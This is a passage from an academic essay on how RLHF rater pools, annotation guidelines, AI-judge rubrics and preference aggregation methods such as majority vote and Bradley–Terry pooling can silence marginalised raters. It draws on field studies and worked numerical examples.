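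Suppose a rater in Caracas has to decide whether a joke about Venezuelan migrants is harmful. She thinks it is, but the guidelines present similar jokes about other nationalities as harmless, the client has rejected some of her earlier labels without explanation, and she needs the money. She clicks "not harmful". Her case fits Dotson's account well: speaking up could cost her income, and the client has given her reason to think it won't understand, probably because nobody who wrote the guidelines knows how such jokes are used against Venezuelans.

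Other raters may give in to the same pressure without being smothered in Dotson's sense. A rater might prefer short answers but choose long ones because the client seems to like them. She is hiding her opinion for money, not because of anyone's ignorance about a group she belongs to. And a rater who applies the client's policy because the client openly asked her to isn't withholding testimony.

There is good evidence that many raters are under this kind of pressure. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) studied three labelling platforms operating in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, using 210 instruction documents and interviews with 41 workers, six managers and eight of the people who commissioned the work. It found that the instructions imposed the clients' classifications, and that poverty and dependence on the work made raters "obedient to instructions".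 Clients may pay only a few cents for a task, workers usually lack the protections of ordinary employment, and managers or algorithms check whether they comply. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020), based on earlier fieldwork at two image-labelling companies, similarly found that the interests and priorities of people higher up shaped how raters interpreted the images.

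Munir and colleagues go further and write that the threat of non-payment makes raters in the global South suppress their own cultural knowledge and guess "what the requester wants". They call this performative alignment, and cite Miceli and Posada along with other field studies. The interviews make this plausible, but they can't show how many labels would change without the threat. Obeying an instruction also differs from guessing an unstated preference, and much of this research concerns labelling in general rather than the comparisons used to train chatbots.

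The same rules put more pressure on some raters than on others. A student in California may be annoyed to lose an afternoon's pay for an unpopular answer, while a rater in Venezuela who supports her family with the work may not be able to risk giving one. This can happen even if the client has no opinion about Venezuelans. Raters in her position who stay silent do so because of an economic disadvantage they already had outside the pool, and the client profits from that disadvantage because poorer workers are cheaper to hire. This makes the case for structural injustice stronger than it would be if the same rule silenced a random selection of raters.

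Smothering is hard to detect because it makes the data look better. When raters hide their disagreements, inter-rater agreement rises and spam filters remove fewer people. Fleisig and colleagues' test can't detect it either, because they judged each filter against the labels that genuine raters actually gave. A developer could investigate by promising a random half of its raters that they would be paid regardless of their answers, then comparing their labels with everyone else's. If the promise changed the answers of raters in Caracas far more than those of raters in California, that would suggest the raters in Caracas had been hiding disagreements.

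## Preferences that the guidelines leave no way to express

A woman hired as a rater might find that none of the available answers matches what she thinks, even if the developer keeps her in the pool and promises to pay her regardless of how she answers. The annotation guidelines fix the categories and the scale she must use, and the developer picks the outputs she compares. If her objection to an output doesn't fit, she has to leave it out or record it as something else.

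Carmita Wood had similar trouble at the unemployment office, where none of the available descriptions fitted what had happened to her. But raters can be unable to express a preference for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Missing, unshared and refused concepts

In the kind of gap that Fricker describes, nobody has an adequate concept for an experience, not even the people who have it. Any example of a gap that still exists has to be partly invented, since describing the experience supplies some of the missing concept. Suppose that several raters have spent years looking after a disabled parent without pay. They compare two replies to a user in the same position, who writes that she is exhausted. Both replies give the same practical advice, but Answer A also tells her that she is selfless and that her mother is lucky to have her. The praise bothers all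 the raters, but none of them can say why, and each suspects that her own reaction is just ingratitude. Some choose A, some choose B, and the developer sees no pattern.

Adding a category to the guidelines wouldn't help these raters, because nobody knows what the category should be. They would need to talk to one another, as Wood did with other women, until they realized they shared the reaction and could describe it. Developers often have raters work separately so that they don't copy or influence one another. This precaution is sensible, but it also prevents raters from discovering reactions they share.

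In *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011), the philosopher Rebecca Mason objects that Fricker mistakes the concepts of dominant groups for the concepts of everyone. A marginalised group may understand its own experience perfectly well and fail only to make others understand it, because its tools for interpreting that experience haven't entered general use. Trystan Goetze calls this hermeneutical dissent in a 2018 article that tries to make room for it in Fricker's theory. Goetze still counts it as hermeneutical injustice, because the experience remains unintelligible to someone when it matters.

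Many autistic people use the word "masking" for hiding their autistic traits to pass as non-autistic, and say that it exhausts them. Suppose an autistic user asks a chatbot how to get on better at work. Answer A suggests practising eye contact and copying his colleagues' small talk. Answer B suggests asking for instructions in writing. Under the guidelines, raters score answers for accuracy, politeness and usefulness. An autistic rater sees that answer A recommends masking, but no category lets her record it. The developer could fix this fairly easily by asking autistic people what the guidelines leave out and adding it.

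Suppose she writes to the developer and explains masking. The design team reads her message, decides its existing category of "social skills advice" is good enough, and keeps rewarding answers that recommend eye contact. Gaile Pohlhaus (2012) calls this wilful hermeneutical ignorance, in which people in a dominant position refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from their own experience. Pohlhaus reinterprets Tom Robinson's trial as an example. Kristie Dotson (2012) calls the wrong that such ignorance does to knowers, who can't contribute what they know, contributory injustice.

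The team already has an explanation of masking, so another won't help. The rater needs someone with the power to make the team reconsider, such as an outside reviewer, a union or a regulator, or she needs the team to give reasons that she can challenge. The team is wilfully ignorant if it refuses to find out whether a concept is any good, but it doesn't have to accept every concept that a rater proposes. It could try out a category for masking with autistic people, find that they apply it in contradictory ways, and look for a better one without being wilfully ignorant.

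Raters whose dissent the guidelines leave no way to express can therefore come to suffer contributory injustice without any change in the guidelines, once the developer has heard the complaint and dismissed it. The labels would look the same before and after, so anyone who wanted to know which wrong the raters had suffered would have to find out who wrote the guidelines, what people had told those writers and how the writers replied.

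### A threat that fitted no checkbox

Ahmed (2026), in *The disciplinary soul of AI*, describes his research team's visit to a room in Bangladesh where six people were rating more than 4,000 online posts about religious conflict in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. Three were Hindu and three were Muslim, and all spoke Bangla as their first language. Several of the Muslim raters wore conservative dress, and most were students from poor families who badly needed the modest pay. A recruiter moved between the desks, and the raters understood that they could lose the work if they hesitated even for a moment.

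The annotators had to rate the toxicity of each post from one to ten. One young woman came to a post saying it was "hard to put hijab and peace together" and that readers should pick one and ban the other. Under the rules, a two or a three seemed right, because the criteria were all literal, such as whether the post explicitly threatened anyone with bodily harm or attacked a named group for its race or religion. The post did neither and looked like an opinion about policy. But she had grown up in a place where people said such things before real attacks, and she read it as a threat to eliminate a community. According to Ahmed, she had to suppress what she knew and enter a single number.

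This is a clear case of hermeneutical dissent. The young woman knew what kind of threat she was reading, as many people around her would have, but the form had no question about it. A question such as "Does the post suggest that a religious group cannot live peacefully among others?" would have let her record the threat.

The published study closest to this account is *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (Rifat, Safir and colleagues, 2024), which Ahmed co-authored. It also concerns three Hindu and three Muslim raters in Bangladesh who labelled Bangla posts about religious conflict, but many details differ. These raters, four men and two women from the computer science department of one university, labelled 6,046 YouTube comments on a scale from 0 to 4. Rifat and colleagues began their study after the labelling was over, and interviewed the raters in a three-hour group discussion on Zoom.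 The raters said they had enough time, and that the project leaders had moved the deadline to fit around their exams.

Ahmed's essay is therefore the only source for the office, the watchful recruiter and the young woman's reaction to the post about the hijab. He may be describing another project, or he may have changed some details. The published study supports his main complaint, though it makes the work sound less oppressive.

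The project's two leaders used religious keywords to collect the comments but gave the raters no category for faith. They took four of their five categories from a 1990 article on cultural violence by Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist, and added one of their own. A comment scored 0 if it was peaceful, 1 if it concerned social rights, 2 if it justified violence, 3 if it called for forcing people to change their ways or driving them out, and 4 if it called for killing or attack. The raters saw each comment without the video it came from.

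One comment read "May Allah destroy them". This could be a call to attack, or a curse that leaves the matter to God. The guidelines did not cover religious language, and the raters interpreted the comment in different ways. The raters were not unanimous on more than 1,200 comments, about a fifth of the total, and Rifat and colleagues found that comments with religious words were a significant source of the disagreement. Nobody on the project consulted a Hindu or Muslim scholar. One rater looked up unfamiliar Islamic terms on one or two websites and thought this was enough.

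The raters were less unhappy with the scale than Ahmed's essay suggests. One found the numbers "quite handy", and all of them said they wanted to be objective. They could also express some strong reactions with it. A Muslim woman gave a 3 to a comment telling a female journalist that she should wear a hijab, because nobody else had the right to tell her what to wear. Her score recorded how serious she found the comment, but not that she took it as an attack on her own freedom.

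Two final-year undergraduates in Bangladesh, one Hindu and one Muslim, led the work of drawing up these categories. They seem to have been two of the six raters, and they were not powerful outsiders either. They knew that Galtung had written before social media existed, and tried to adapt his categories. But they left out a category for faith, which they didn't know how to justify to other computer scientists. Rifat and colleagues blame the omission on academic norms of standardisation and objectivity. The charge of contributory injustice doesn't fit, because the leaders hadn't refused a better concept that someone offered them. It would fit better if researchers on a later project read the study and still left faith out without giving a reason.

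### Reasons that a comparison doesn't record

Preference comparisons have no categories that could omit a rater's concern. The rater picks the better output by whatever standard she thinks right. In that respect she has more freedom than the young woman with the ten-point scale, but the developer learns only which output she picked.

Suppose a wheelchair user asks a chatbot to help her write to her landlord about a ramp. Answer A is a short letter that says what she needs, while answer B is a long one that also apologises for the trouble. One rater, who uses a wheelchair herself, chooses A because the apology implies that getting into one's own home is a favour. Another rater chooses A because it is short. Their reasons are unrelated, but both choices are recorded only as a preference for A over B.

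The difference shows up when the trained system has to write other letters. Imagine a letter C that is short and apologetic, and a letter D that is long and doesn't apologise. The wheelchair user would prefer D and the other rater would prefer C. To see what the reward model would do, suppose for simplicity that it gives a letter s points for being short and u points for being unapologetic. Answer A has both features and answer B has neither, so

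r_A − r_B = s + u

If 90 out of 100 raters choose A, the best value for this gap is 2.20, as in the example of the deaf raters. But the comparison fixes only the sum of s and u. The reward model fits the raters' choices equally well if it gives all 2.20 points to shortness, all 2.20 to the absence of an apology, or 1.10 to each. The gap between C and D is s − u, so the predicted chance that C wins is 90 per cent in the first case, 10 per cent in the second and 50 per cent in the third. The developer can't tell from the raters' choices which prediction is right.

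The developer could find out by asking raters to compare C with D. A large dataset will also contain some pairs in which length and apology happen not to go together. But a developer can test only for features it has thought of. Length is an obvious one, while someone who has never had to ask for a ramp may not see the apology as a feature. So a rater can make every choice with a concept in mind that isn't shared outside her community, and the people who interpret her choices may never learn of it.

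*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) provides some evidence that identical labels can hide different reasons. It uses HateXplain, a collection of social media posts whose raters labelled each post and highlighted the words that justified the label. For posts on which raters disagreed about whether the language was hateful or merely offensive, the paper measures how far each pair of raters highlighted the same words. It divides the number of words that both marked by the number that at least one marked. If one rater marks three words and the other marks two of those and one more, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5.

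The words raters highlighted had an average overlap of 0.568 when the raters had chosen the same label and 0.586 when they had chosen different labels. That difference is well within what chance would produce, so raters who agreed on a label were no more likely to have based it on the same words than raters who disagreed. Some pairs marked exactly the same words and still chose different labels, which is hard to explain if they were misreading the posts. But highlighted words show little of a rater's reasons, because two people can mark the same slur, one because it is rude and the other because someone shouted it at her last week.

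Asking raters to explain themselves reveals more of their reasons. For *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), researchers labelling hate speech discussed disagreements with their raters and learned how differently they had understood the labels. Such conversations take time, which is probably why few large projects have them. Written comments take less time, but the standard formula for fitting a reward model doesn't use them. Unless a person reads the comments, or the developer adopts a training method that can use them, the wheelchair user's explanation will have no effect.

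### When all the options are alike

A rater can't express a preference for an answer she never sees. Developers usually produce the answers for a comparison by running a language model several times on the same question, with some randomness in its choice of words. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) finds that answers made this way often differ in wording but express much the same values.

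They give the example of a user who writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply about the support of their faith, and others would like a secular reply about giving oneself time to heal. If the model almost always writes the secular kind, a religious rater has to choose among secular replies. Her choice will show the developer which reply she finds kindest or best written, but not that she wanted a religious one.

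Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to find out how much people differ. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample in each country. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing. Each participant saw 20 of them and, for each one, chose among four answers in their own language. Two answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama model.

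Most of the requests concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from a worldwide survey of values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other goes from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which emphasise personal autonomy. The average participant was near the middle of both dimensions, but every country had many people in all four corners of the map they form.

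Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, judge which values the answers expressed. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41 per cent of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59 per cent had preferences more traditional or more concerned with security than any of the models' answers. The models leaned the same way, though less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

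The 41 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks. If the requests were divided evenly, each participant's position on a dimension depended on about seven choices, so a few careless ones could move her outside the models' range. GPT-4o's labels also contained mistakes, matching the researchers' own 80 to 91 per cent of the time. But the most important finding for raters doesn't depend on individual scores. When a model wrote four answers to one request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15 per cent of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30 per cent of the time.

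The problem is worse when a comparison offers two answers rather than four, as many do. If each answer independently has the same chance of being traditional, a 15 per cent chance of at least one among four implies a chance of about 4 per cent for each, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. A pair would then include a traditional answer only roughly 8 per cent of the time.

The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default. When Zhang and colleagues asked a single model to write four responses "that represent diverse values", at least one answer was traditional in 60 per cent of the sets, and at least one expressed survival values in 53 per cent. Their attempts to train models to favour each kind of value mostly failed when the training answers were sampled in the usual way, even with PRISM, an existing dataset whose answers came from 21 models. Training worked much better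 on answers that a single model had written under the new instruction.

The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. Of the annotations, 44 per cent include a written explanation of the choice, so the dataset records some reasons as well as offering more varied options.

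Whether a narrow set of options is also a hermeneutical injustice depends on who it affects. Someone who wanted a religious reply to her grief has an adequate concept of what she wanted, and in many countries she belongs to a large and influential majority. If she has played a full part in shaping her society's concepts, the missing option is a flaw in the dataset and perhaps unfair to her as a customer, but she isn't hermeneutically marginalised in general. The charge is stronger for a religious minority with little influence on schools, newspapers and the law. Varying the answers along two well-known dimensions may not help this minority much, because the value it cares about may lie on neither, so the developer still has to know, or ask, what a diverse set of answers would include.

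### Rubrics in place of raters

When a model supplies the comparisons, its guidelines are either the principles in its prompt or a rubric, a list of criteria with points for meeting them. These guidelines can have all the same omissions. In 2024, for example, OpenAI researchers described a method in which a language model checks an answer against short statements, such as whether it contains an apology or sounds judgmental, and a formula combines the results into a score. They designed such statements mainly to govern how a chatbot refuses dangerous requests, where a brief apology does no harm. But if someone reused a point for apologies in a rubric for writing letters, it would raise the score of the letter that apologises for needing a ramp. A human rater might hesitate over that letter, but a model applying the rubric would award the point to it and to every similar letter.

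If the prompt gives a broader principle, such as choosing the less harmful answer, the judging model has to rely on an idea of harm that it picked up in training. Kay and colleagues use the term "hermeneutical ignorance" for generative AI that lacks the interpretive frameworks to understand some human experiences. They also report Giorgia Pozzi's argument that software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse in effect determines what "addiction" means in a patient's case, without anyone deciding that it should. A judging model may similarly determine what counts as harm in millions of comparisons, although its developer only wrote the word "harmful" and thought the meaning was clear.

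For the 2025 study *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Mahika Phutane and colleagues collected social media comments directed at disabled people, then had disabled people and AI systems rate how toxic and how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) each comment was. The systems included large language models and classifiers that websites use to detect abuse. The systems rated the comments as less toxic than disabled people did, while their ratings of ableism varied more. Disabled people who read the language models' reasoning found that the explanations lacked nuance and made wrong assumptions. In their review of data labelling, Munir and colleagues also mention research in which models underestimated ableist microaggressions, the small slights that disabled people meet in daily life.

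A rubric that covers only insults and threats would not flag a comment such as "You're so brave for going out on your own!" Many disabled people would recognise the comment as condescending, because it treats an ordinary errand as a feat. This is another case of hermeneutical dissent, since the concept they use is well established among disabled people but missing from the rubric. The developer could work with them to write a criterion for it.

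The study examined comment moderation and didn't test whether training a chatbot on such judgments makes it more condescending. That seems likely if the same kind of model supplies the comparisons, but how much would depend on the rubric, the judging model and the share of the training data that model supplied. Newer models may be better at noticing condescension. If a developer names condescension in the rubric and gives examples, a model may detect it more consistently than a pool of human raters who have never encountered it.

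A test used to choose AI judges shows how a different sort of concept can disappear. For *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026), researchers tested 17 language models on 5,000 texts to see whether they could label hate speech in Bangla. They told each model to act as a rater with a certain identity, such as a woman, and then repeated the task with another, such as a man. If the label changed from "harassment" to "not hateful", they counted the change as evidence of bias. They were looking for a model whose labels stayed the same.

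It is reasonable to want consistent labels from software. A language model has no experience of being a woman, so a label that changes with a word in its prompt may reflect only a stereotype about women. But women and men may really differ about which remarks amount to harassment, and a test that rewards consistency can't show whose view the consistent label expresses. A developer could choose the most consistent model and get one that consistently applies the men's view.

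AI feedback does make it easier to add concepts that the guidelines have left out. Retraining thousands of human raters is slow and doesn't change the labels they have already given. With AI feedback, a developer can add a criterion for masking or condescension, rerun the judging model, and relabel the whole dataset in days. Outsiders can also read a published rubric, which they can't do with raters' private standards. This makes it easier for them to say what is missing and harder for the developer to claim that it didn't know. Some developers have asked members of the public to help write the principles.

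### The objection that every category loses something

*Unheard and Misunderstood*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology (Mockaitytė, 2025), is the most direct application of hermeneutical injustice to RLHF. Mockaitytė reviewed how AI companies say they collect and use feedback, and asked at each stage whether the process could represent adults with ADHD, allow for their ways of communicating and preserve their voice. She cites research showing that adults with ADHD tend to tell stories with more words and a looser structure. She argues that raters cannot express themselves this way through thumbs up or down, rankings or seven-point scales, that reward models may then penalise unusual phrasing, and that further training may push a system towards a uniform style. She adds that even if people with ADHD made up the same share of raters as of the population, the majority's choices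 could still outweigh theirs.

The thesis is a student's conceptual argument and includes no measurements of effects on models or users. Parts of it are plausible and would be easy to test, for example by checking whether a reward model lowers the score of a rambling but accurate answer. Its argument about feedback formats is weaker, because a thumbs-up button has no room for anybody's way of telling a story. It reduces the opinion of a professor who writes concisely just as drastically as that of a rater with ADHD. If that is an injustice, then so is asking anyone to fill in a form.

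Ahmed grants that any rich human experience loses something when people force it into a checkbox. He replies that religion matters too much to be treated this way, because for the communities he describes it is the "grammar of right and wrong itself". Only a significant experience can give rise to hermeneutical injustice, but significance alone isn't enough. No scale can capture a parent's grief for a child either, and that failure isn't unjust to anyone.

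For the failure to be a hermeneutical injustice, hermeneutical marginalisation must also have helped to cause it. This means that people couldn't prevent the loss because others had shut them out of drawing the categories. Suppose that a form for reporting offensive answers has separate boxes for race, sex, religion and "other". Insults about someone's caste and insults about someone's football team both go under "other", and the form loses the same amount of information in each case. But Dalits, whom the caste system treats as the lowest group, have long been underrepresented in the universities, newspapers and companies where people decide which kinds of insult deserve a name. If the engineers who designed the form never had to think about caste, that history helps explain why the form has no box for caste. Nobody has kept football supporters out of public life, and they can easily make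 others understand what an insult to their team means.

This suggests asking whether the form would have been different if the people it fails had had a fair share in designing it, though that is often hard to answer. In the project that Rifat and colleagues studied, a Hindu and a Muslim designed the categories but still left out faith. They controlled the form but had little influence over what computer scientists would accept as rigorous. So a developer can't show that its categories are fair merely by pointing to a member of the affected group on the design team, because it also matters what that person was free to change.

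Members of a group also disagree with each other. The Muslim rater who objected when a stranger told a journalist to wear a hijab called the remark oppression, while some other Muslims would call it sincere religious advice. If the project had added a category for faith, someone would have had to decide whose view it should follow, and people with little power inside a religious community might have been ignored again. A concept also isn't correct just because a marginalised group uses it. Some believers might want a category of "insult to religion" so wide that a chatbot trained on it would refuse to discuss anyone's religious doubts. The developer owes them a fair hearing and a reason for its decision, but it can still reject the category.

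Developers can't keep adding boxes to the rating form, because raters take longer over a long form and apply rare categories less reliably. This is a good reason to leave some things out, including some that matter to marginalised people, but it applies equally to the boxes already on the form. If a developer keeps a box that raters hardly ever use and says it has no room for one about caste, the need to keep the form short doesn't explain its choice.

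## When combining answers silences a minority

A rater can pass the screening test, find and choose a category that fits her view, and still have no effect on the finished system because other raters outnumber her. Being outnumbered doesn't by itself mean that anyone doubted her word.

Suppose five raters say whether a weather app should sound chatty or brief. Three prefer brief, so the developer makes the app brief. The developer overrules the other two without disbelieving them, since it accepts that they would enjoy a chattier app. Now suppose the same five judge whether a message between two teenagers is a threat, and only the two in the minority know the slang. If the developer goes with the other three, it ignores the raters best able to judge the message.

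Combining raters' answers becomes an epistemic wrong when the minority is better placed to know the answer and the developer's rule gives it no credit for that, or when the developer records dissent as error. For example, outvoting two raters about a weather app was harmless, but a note that they "got the weather app wrong" would misdescribe them. Neither wrong is automatically a testimonial injustice, which also requires that the loss of credit track social identity and result from prejudice or a structural equivalent. A rater hired only to copy the designers' judgment was never offered a vote, so she can't complain of being outvoted.

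### Majority labels

The simplest way to combine labels is to keep the label most raters chose and discard the rest. This often makes labels more accurate. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. If five raters are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of a larger panel is right even more often.

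When raters are usually wrong, the same arithmetic means that adding more of them makes the majority's label less accurate. African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who don't speak it often perceive it as obscene or offensive. Suppose that AAL speakers recognise a certain kind of friendly message as friendly 90 per cent of the time, other people do so only 40 per cent of the time, and AAL speakers make up a tenth of the pool. A rater picked at random is then right 45 per cent of the time. A majority of five such raters is right 41 per cent of the time, and a majority of 25 only 31 per cent, although a single AAL speaker would be right 90 per cent of the time.

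If the developer treats the majority label as the correct answer, AAL speakers who recognised a greeting look unreliable, just as the raters who recognised the slur did. The label also affects which model the developer keeps, because a model that reads the message as AAL speakers do will score worse on the test than one that has learned the majority's mistake.

### Why pooled comparisons miss strong preferences

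Developers of language models often train the reward model on every choice instead of the majority label. This can still favour an output that does more harm than good, even though it seems fairer because dissenting choices count.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. The company asks its users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This saves richer students a little reading, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

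For example, suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Suppose that 70 per cent of raters gain 1 from A compared with B, and the other 30 per cent lose 5. A's average benefit over B is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so B is better on average. Suppose also that each rater chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, using her own benefits as the scores.

| Raters | Share of pool | Benefit of A over B | Chance of choosing A | Choices of A, as a share of all choices |
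|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer students | 70% | +1 | 73.1% | 51.2% |
| Poorer students | 30% | −5 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.8 on average | 51.4% | 51.4% |

A wins 51.4 per cent of the comparisons. The reward model gives each answer one score for everybody, so the best fit puts A's score above the other answer's by the natural logarithm of 0.51375/0.48625, or about 0.055. Training therefore favours A, even though it is worse on average.

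This happens because each choice records which answer a rater prefers and almost nothing about how strongly she prefers it. If the poorer students lost only 1 from A, they would choose it 27 per cent of the time, and A would win 59 per cent of all comparisons. Raising their loss to 5 lowers A's share to 51.4 per cent, but raising it to 50 lowers that share only to 51.2 per cent. By then they always choose B, and a rater who always chooses B has no way to show that more is at stake for her. Increasing poorer students from 30 to 32 per cent of the pool would matter more, because B would then narrowly win.

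A lead of 51.4 per cent may look too small to matter, but the last stage of training can widen it. Developers usually penalise the system for moving away from its starting point, and the strength of that penalty, here called k, controls how far it follows the reward model. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive what training produces if it fully succeeds. For a system that starts out equally likely to give either answer, their result is:

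odds of giving A rather than B = (p / (1 − p))^(1/k)

Here p is the share of comparisons that A wins. Slocum and colleagues report that k is typically between 0.01 and 0.1. At k = 0.1, an answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer has odds of 4^10 to 1, so the system gives it 99.9999 per cent of the time. The answer without the grant would appear about 63 per cent of the time at k = 0.1, and 99.6 per cent at k = 0.01. With no penalty, the system would always give the more popular answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) illustrates this with a split of 51 to 49.

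### The Borda result

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training ranks outputs by their Borda count, a score from a well-known voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against the other outputs. With more than two outputs, this ranking doesn't simply follow the majority.

Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60 per cent of choices against each of the others, so its average is 60 per cent. Answer B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score, although most raters prefer A to B. The minority's dislike of A affected this result because they ranked A below C as well as below B.

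If the developer had left out C, A would have won. A minority's strong preference between two outputs affects the result only if the comparisons include others that the minority ranks between them, and the developer decides which outputs to include. Even then, only the number of outputs a rater ranks between the two counts, so being able to afford college may count no more than saving a few seconds of reading.

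The proof assumes that the developer has unlimited data and chooses the pairs uniformly at random from all possible outputs, and that the reward model can give each output any score. In practice, data are limited, the pairs are usually answers that a language model was likely to write, and a reward model that raises the score of one answer also raises the scores of similar ones. The result is therefore a guide to what pooling tends to do, but it may not predict the ranking in a particular dataset.

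Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that pooling gives the same ranking as average benefit if people's individual departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved pattern for every output. Ordinary carelessness might meet these conditions, but the grant example doesn't, because the grant matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other.

A better formula can't fully solve the problem if the developer has only anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit a training method may lose in the worst case. Suppose a rater with the strongest possible preference chooses her favourite 99.3 per cent of the time, as the poorer students do. If each rater makes one comparison, the paper's bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best achievable average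 benefit. The bound comes from cases constructed to be as hard as possible, and losses on ordinary data may be much smaller.

A developer that knows which choices came from the poorer students can calculate the correct average. Those students choose A 0.7 per cent of the time, which implies a difference of −5, while the others choose it 73.1 per cent of the time, which implies +1. Weighting these differences by group size gives −0.8. But the calculation assumes that people who choose more consistently have more at stake. A rater who is more consistent only because she reads more carefully would also appear to have more at stake.

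### The case for majority rule

Developers have good reason to hesitate before routinely asking raters how strongly they feel and weighting their judgments accordingly. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that for two options, majority rule is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one more vote break a tie. A developer that departs from majority rule has to explain why one rater's answer should count for more than another's.

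Majority rule between two options also gives raters no reason to lie. If the developer counted strength of feeling, a rater who slightly preferred B could claim to prefer it strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count has a similar weakness. In the example with three answers, the 60 raters who prefer A could falsely rank B last. B's average would fall from 70 to 40, and A would win with 60.

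Some strong feelings shouldn't count. Suppose 5 per cent of raters are enraged by any picture of a mixed-race couple and report a loss of 50 from seeing one, while everyone else gains 1. The average benefit is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 50, or −1.55, so a system that maximised it would stop producing such pictures. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". The complaint about the Pell Grant depends on what the poorer students stand to lose, not just on how strongly they feel.

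Finally, disagreement may be noise. Slocum and colleagues report that researchers blame random error for much of the disagreement in the dataset Anthropic used to train a helpful and harmless assistant. When disagreement is random error, giving extra weight to the majority removes mistakes.

### Persistent minorities

These arguments are strongest when different people lose on different questions. Philosophers of democracy such as Thomas Christiano worry about persistent minorities, groups that the same majority outvotes on nearly every question. Suppose 70 per cent of raters win each of 100 votes. If the winning side changes at random, everyone wins about 70 times. If the same 30 per cent always lose, they never win and everyone else wins 100 times. The average number of wins is 70 in both cases, but in the second case the results would be the same if the losing raters hadn't voted.

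Majority rule may be unfair in a rater pool even if it is fair in a parliament. A minority in a democracy can campaign, bargain with other groups, and try to become the majority next time. Raters usually work alone, never see how others voted, and can't explain to them why an answer is condescending.

A minority that is always outvoted may still have a complaint about power rather than credibility. Religious raters might always lose to secular ones over the tone of a condolence message, even though the developer believes everything they say about their own tastes. The complaint becomes epistemic if the developer treats their losses as evidence of poor judgment, or keeps overruling them on matters they understand better than the majority does.

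### Measuring who loses

In *From Efficiency to Equity*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2025) use measures of economic inequality to check whether a model trained on many people's preferences represents some of them worse than others. They calculate how often the model wrongly predicts each person's choices, or how large its errors are. One measure uses only the extremes, such as the error for the worst-represented user or the gap between the best- and worst-represented. The idea comes from John Rawls, who judged institutions by how the worst-off fare under them.

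Another measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It is 0 when everyone has the same error and approaches 1 when a few people have nearly all of it:

G = (sum of |E_u − E_v| over all ordered pairs of users) / (2 × n² × average error)

Here E_u and E_v are the errors for two users, and n is the number of users. Suppose a model always predicts the majority's choice in the 100 votes. If losses are spread evenly, its error is 0.3 for everyone, and G is 0. If the same 30 per cent always lose, its error is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, and G is 0.7. The average error is 0.3 in both cases, so a developer that looked only at the average would miss the difference.

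Gowaikar and colleagues tried the measures on three datasets. Pick-a-Pic contains more than 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. AI-EDI-Space contains 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street scenes by 22 people, chosen to include under-represented groups. Jester contains ratings of 100 jokes, and the researchers used those from 1,000 people with especially varied tastes. The table gives some of their results. The Pick-a-Pic results cover people who had choices in the training data and more than 20 test comparisons.

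| Dataset and method | Average result | Largest gap between two people | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, general image model | 51.3% accuracy | 92 points | 0.11 |
| Pick-a-Pic, model trained on the comparisons | 65.4% accuracy | 92 points | 0.08 |
| AI-EDI-Space, normalised scores | 51.1% accuracy | 6.6 points | 0.009 |
| Jester, normalised scores | 0.27 squared error | 0.76 | 0.14 |
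| Jester, Mehestan scaling | 0.89 squared error | 2.19 | 0.10 |

On Pick-a-Pic, training improved the average and reduced the Gini coefficient, but the gap between the best- and worst-represented people stayed at 92 points. Luck explains some of this gap. If a model's true accuracy for someone is 65 per cent, her result on 20 comparisons will typically be off by about 11 points. But the standard deviation across users was 18.5 points, more than luck alone would produce.

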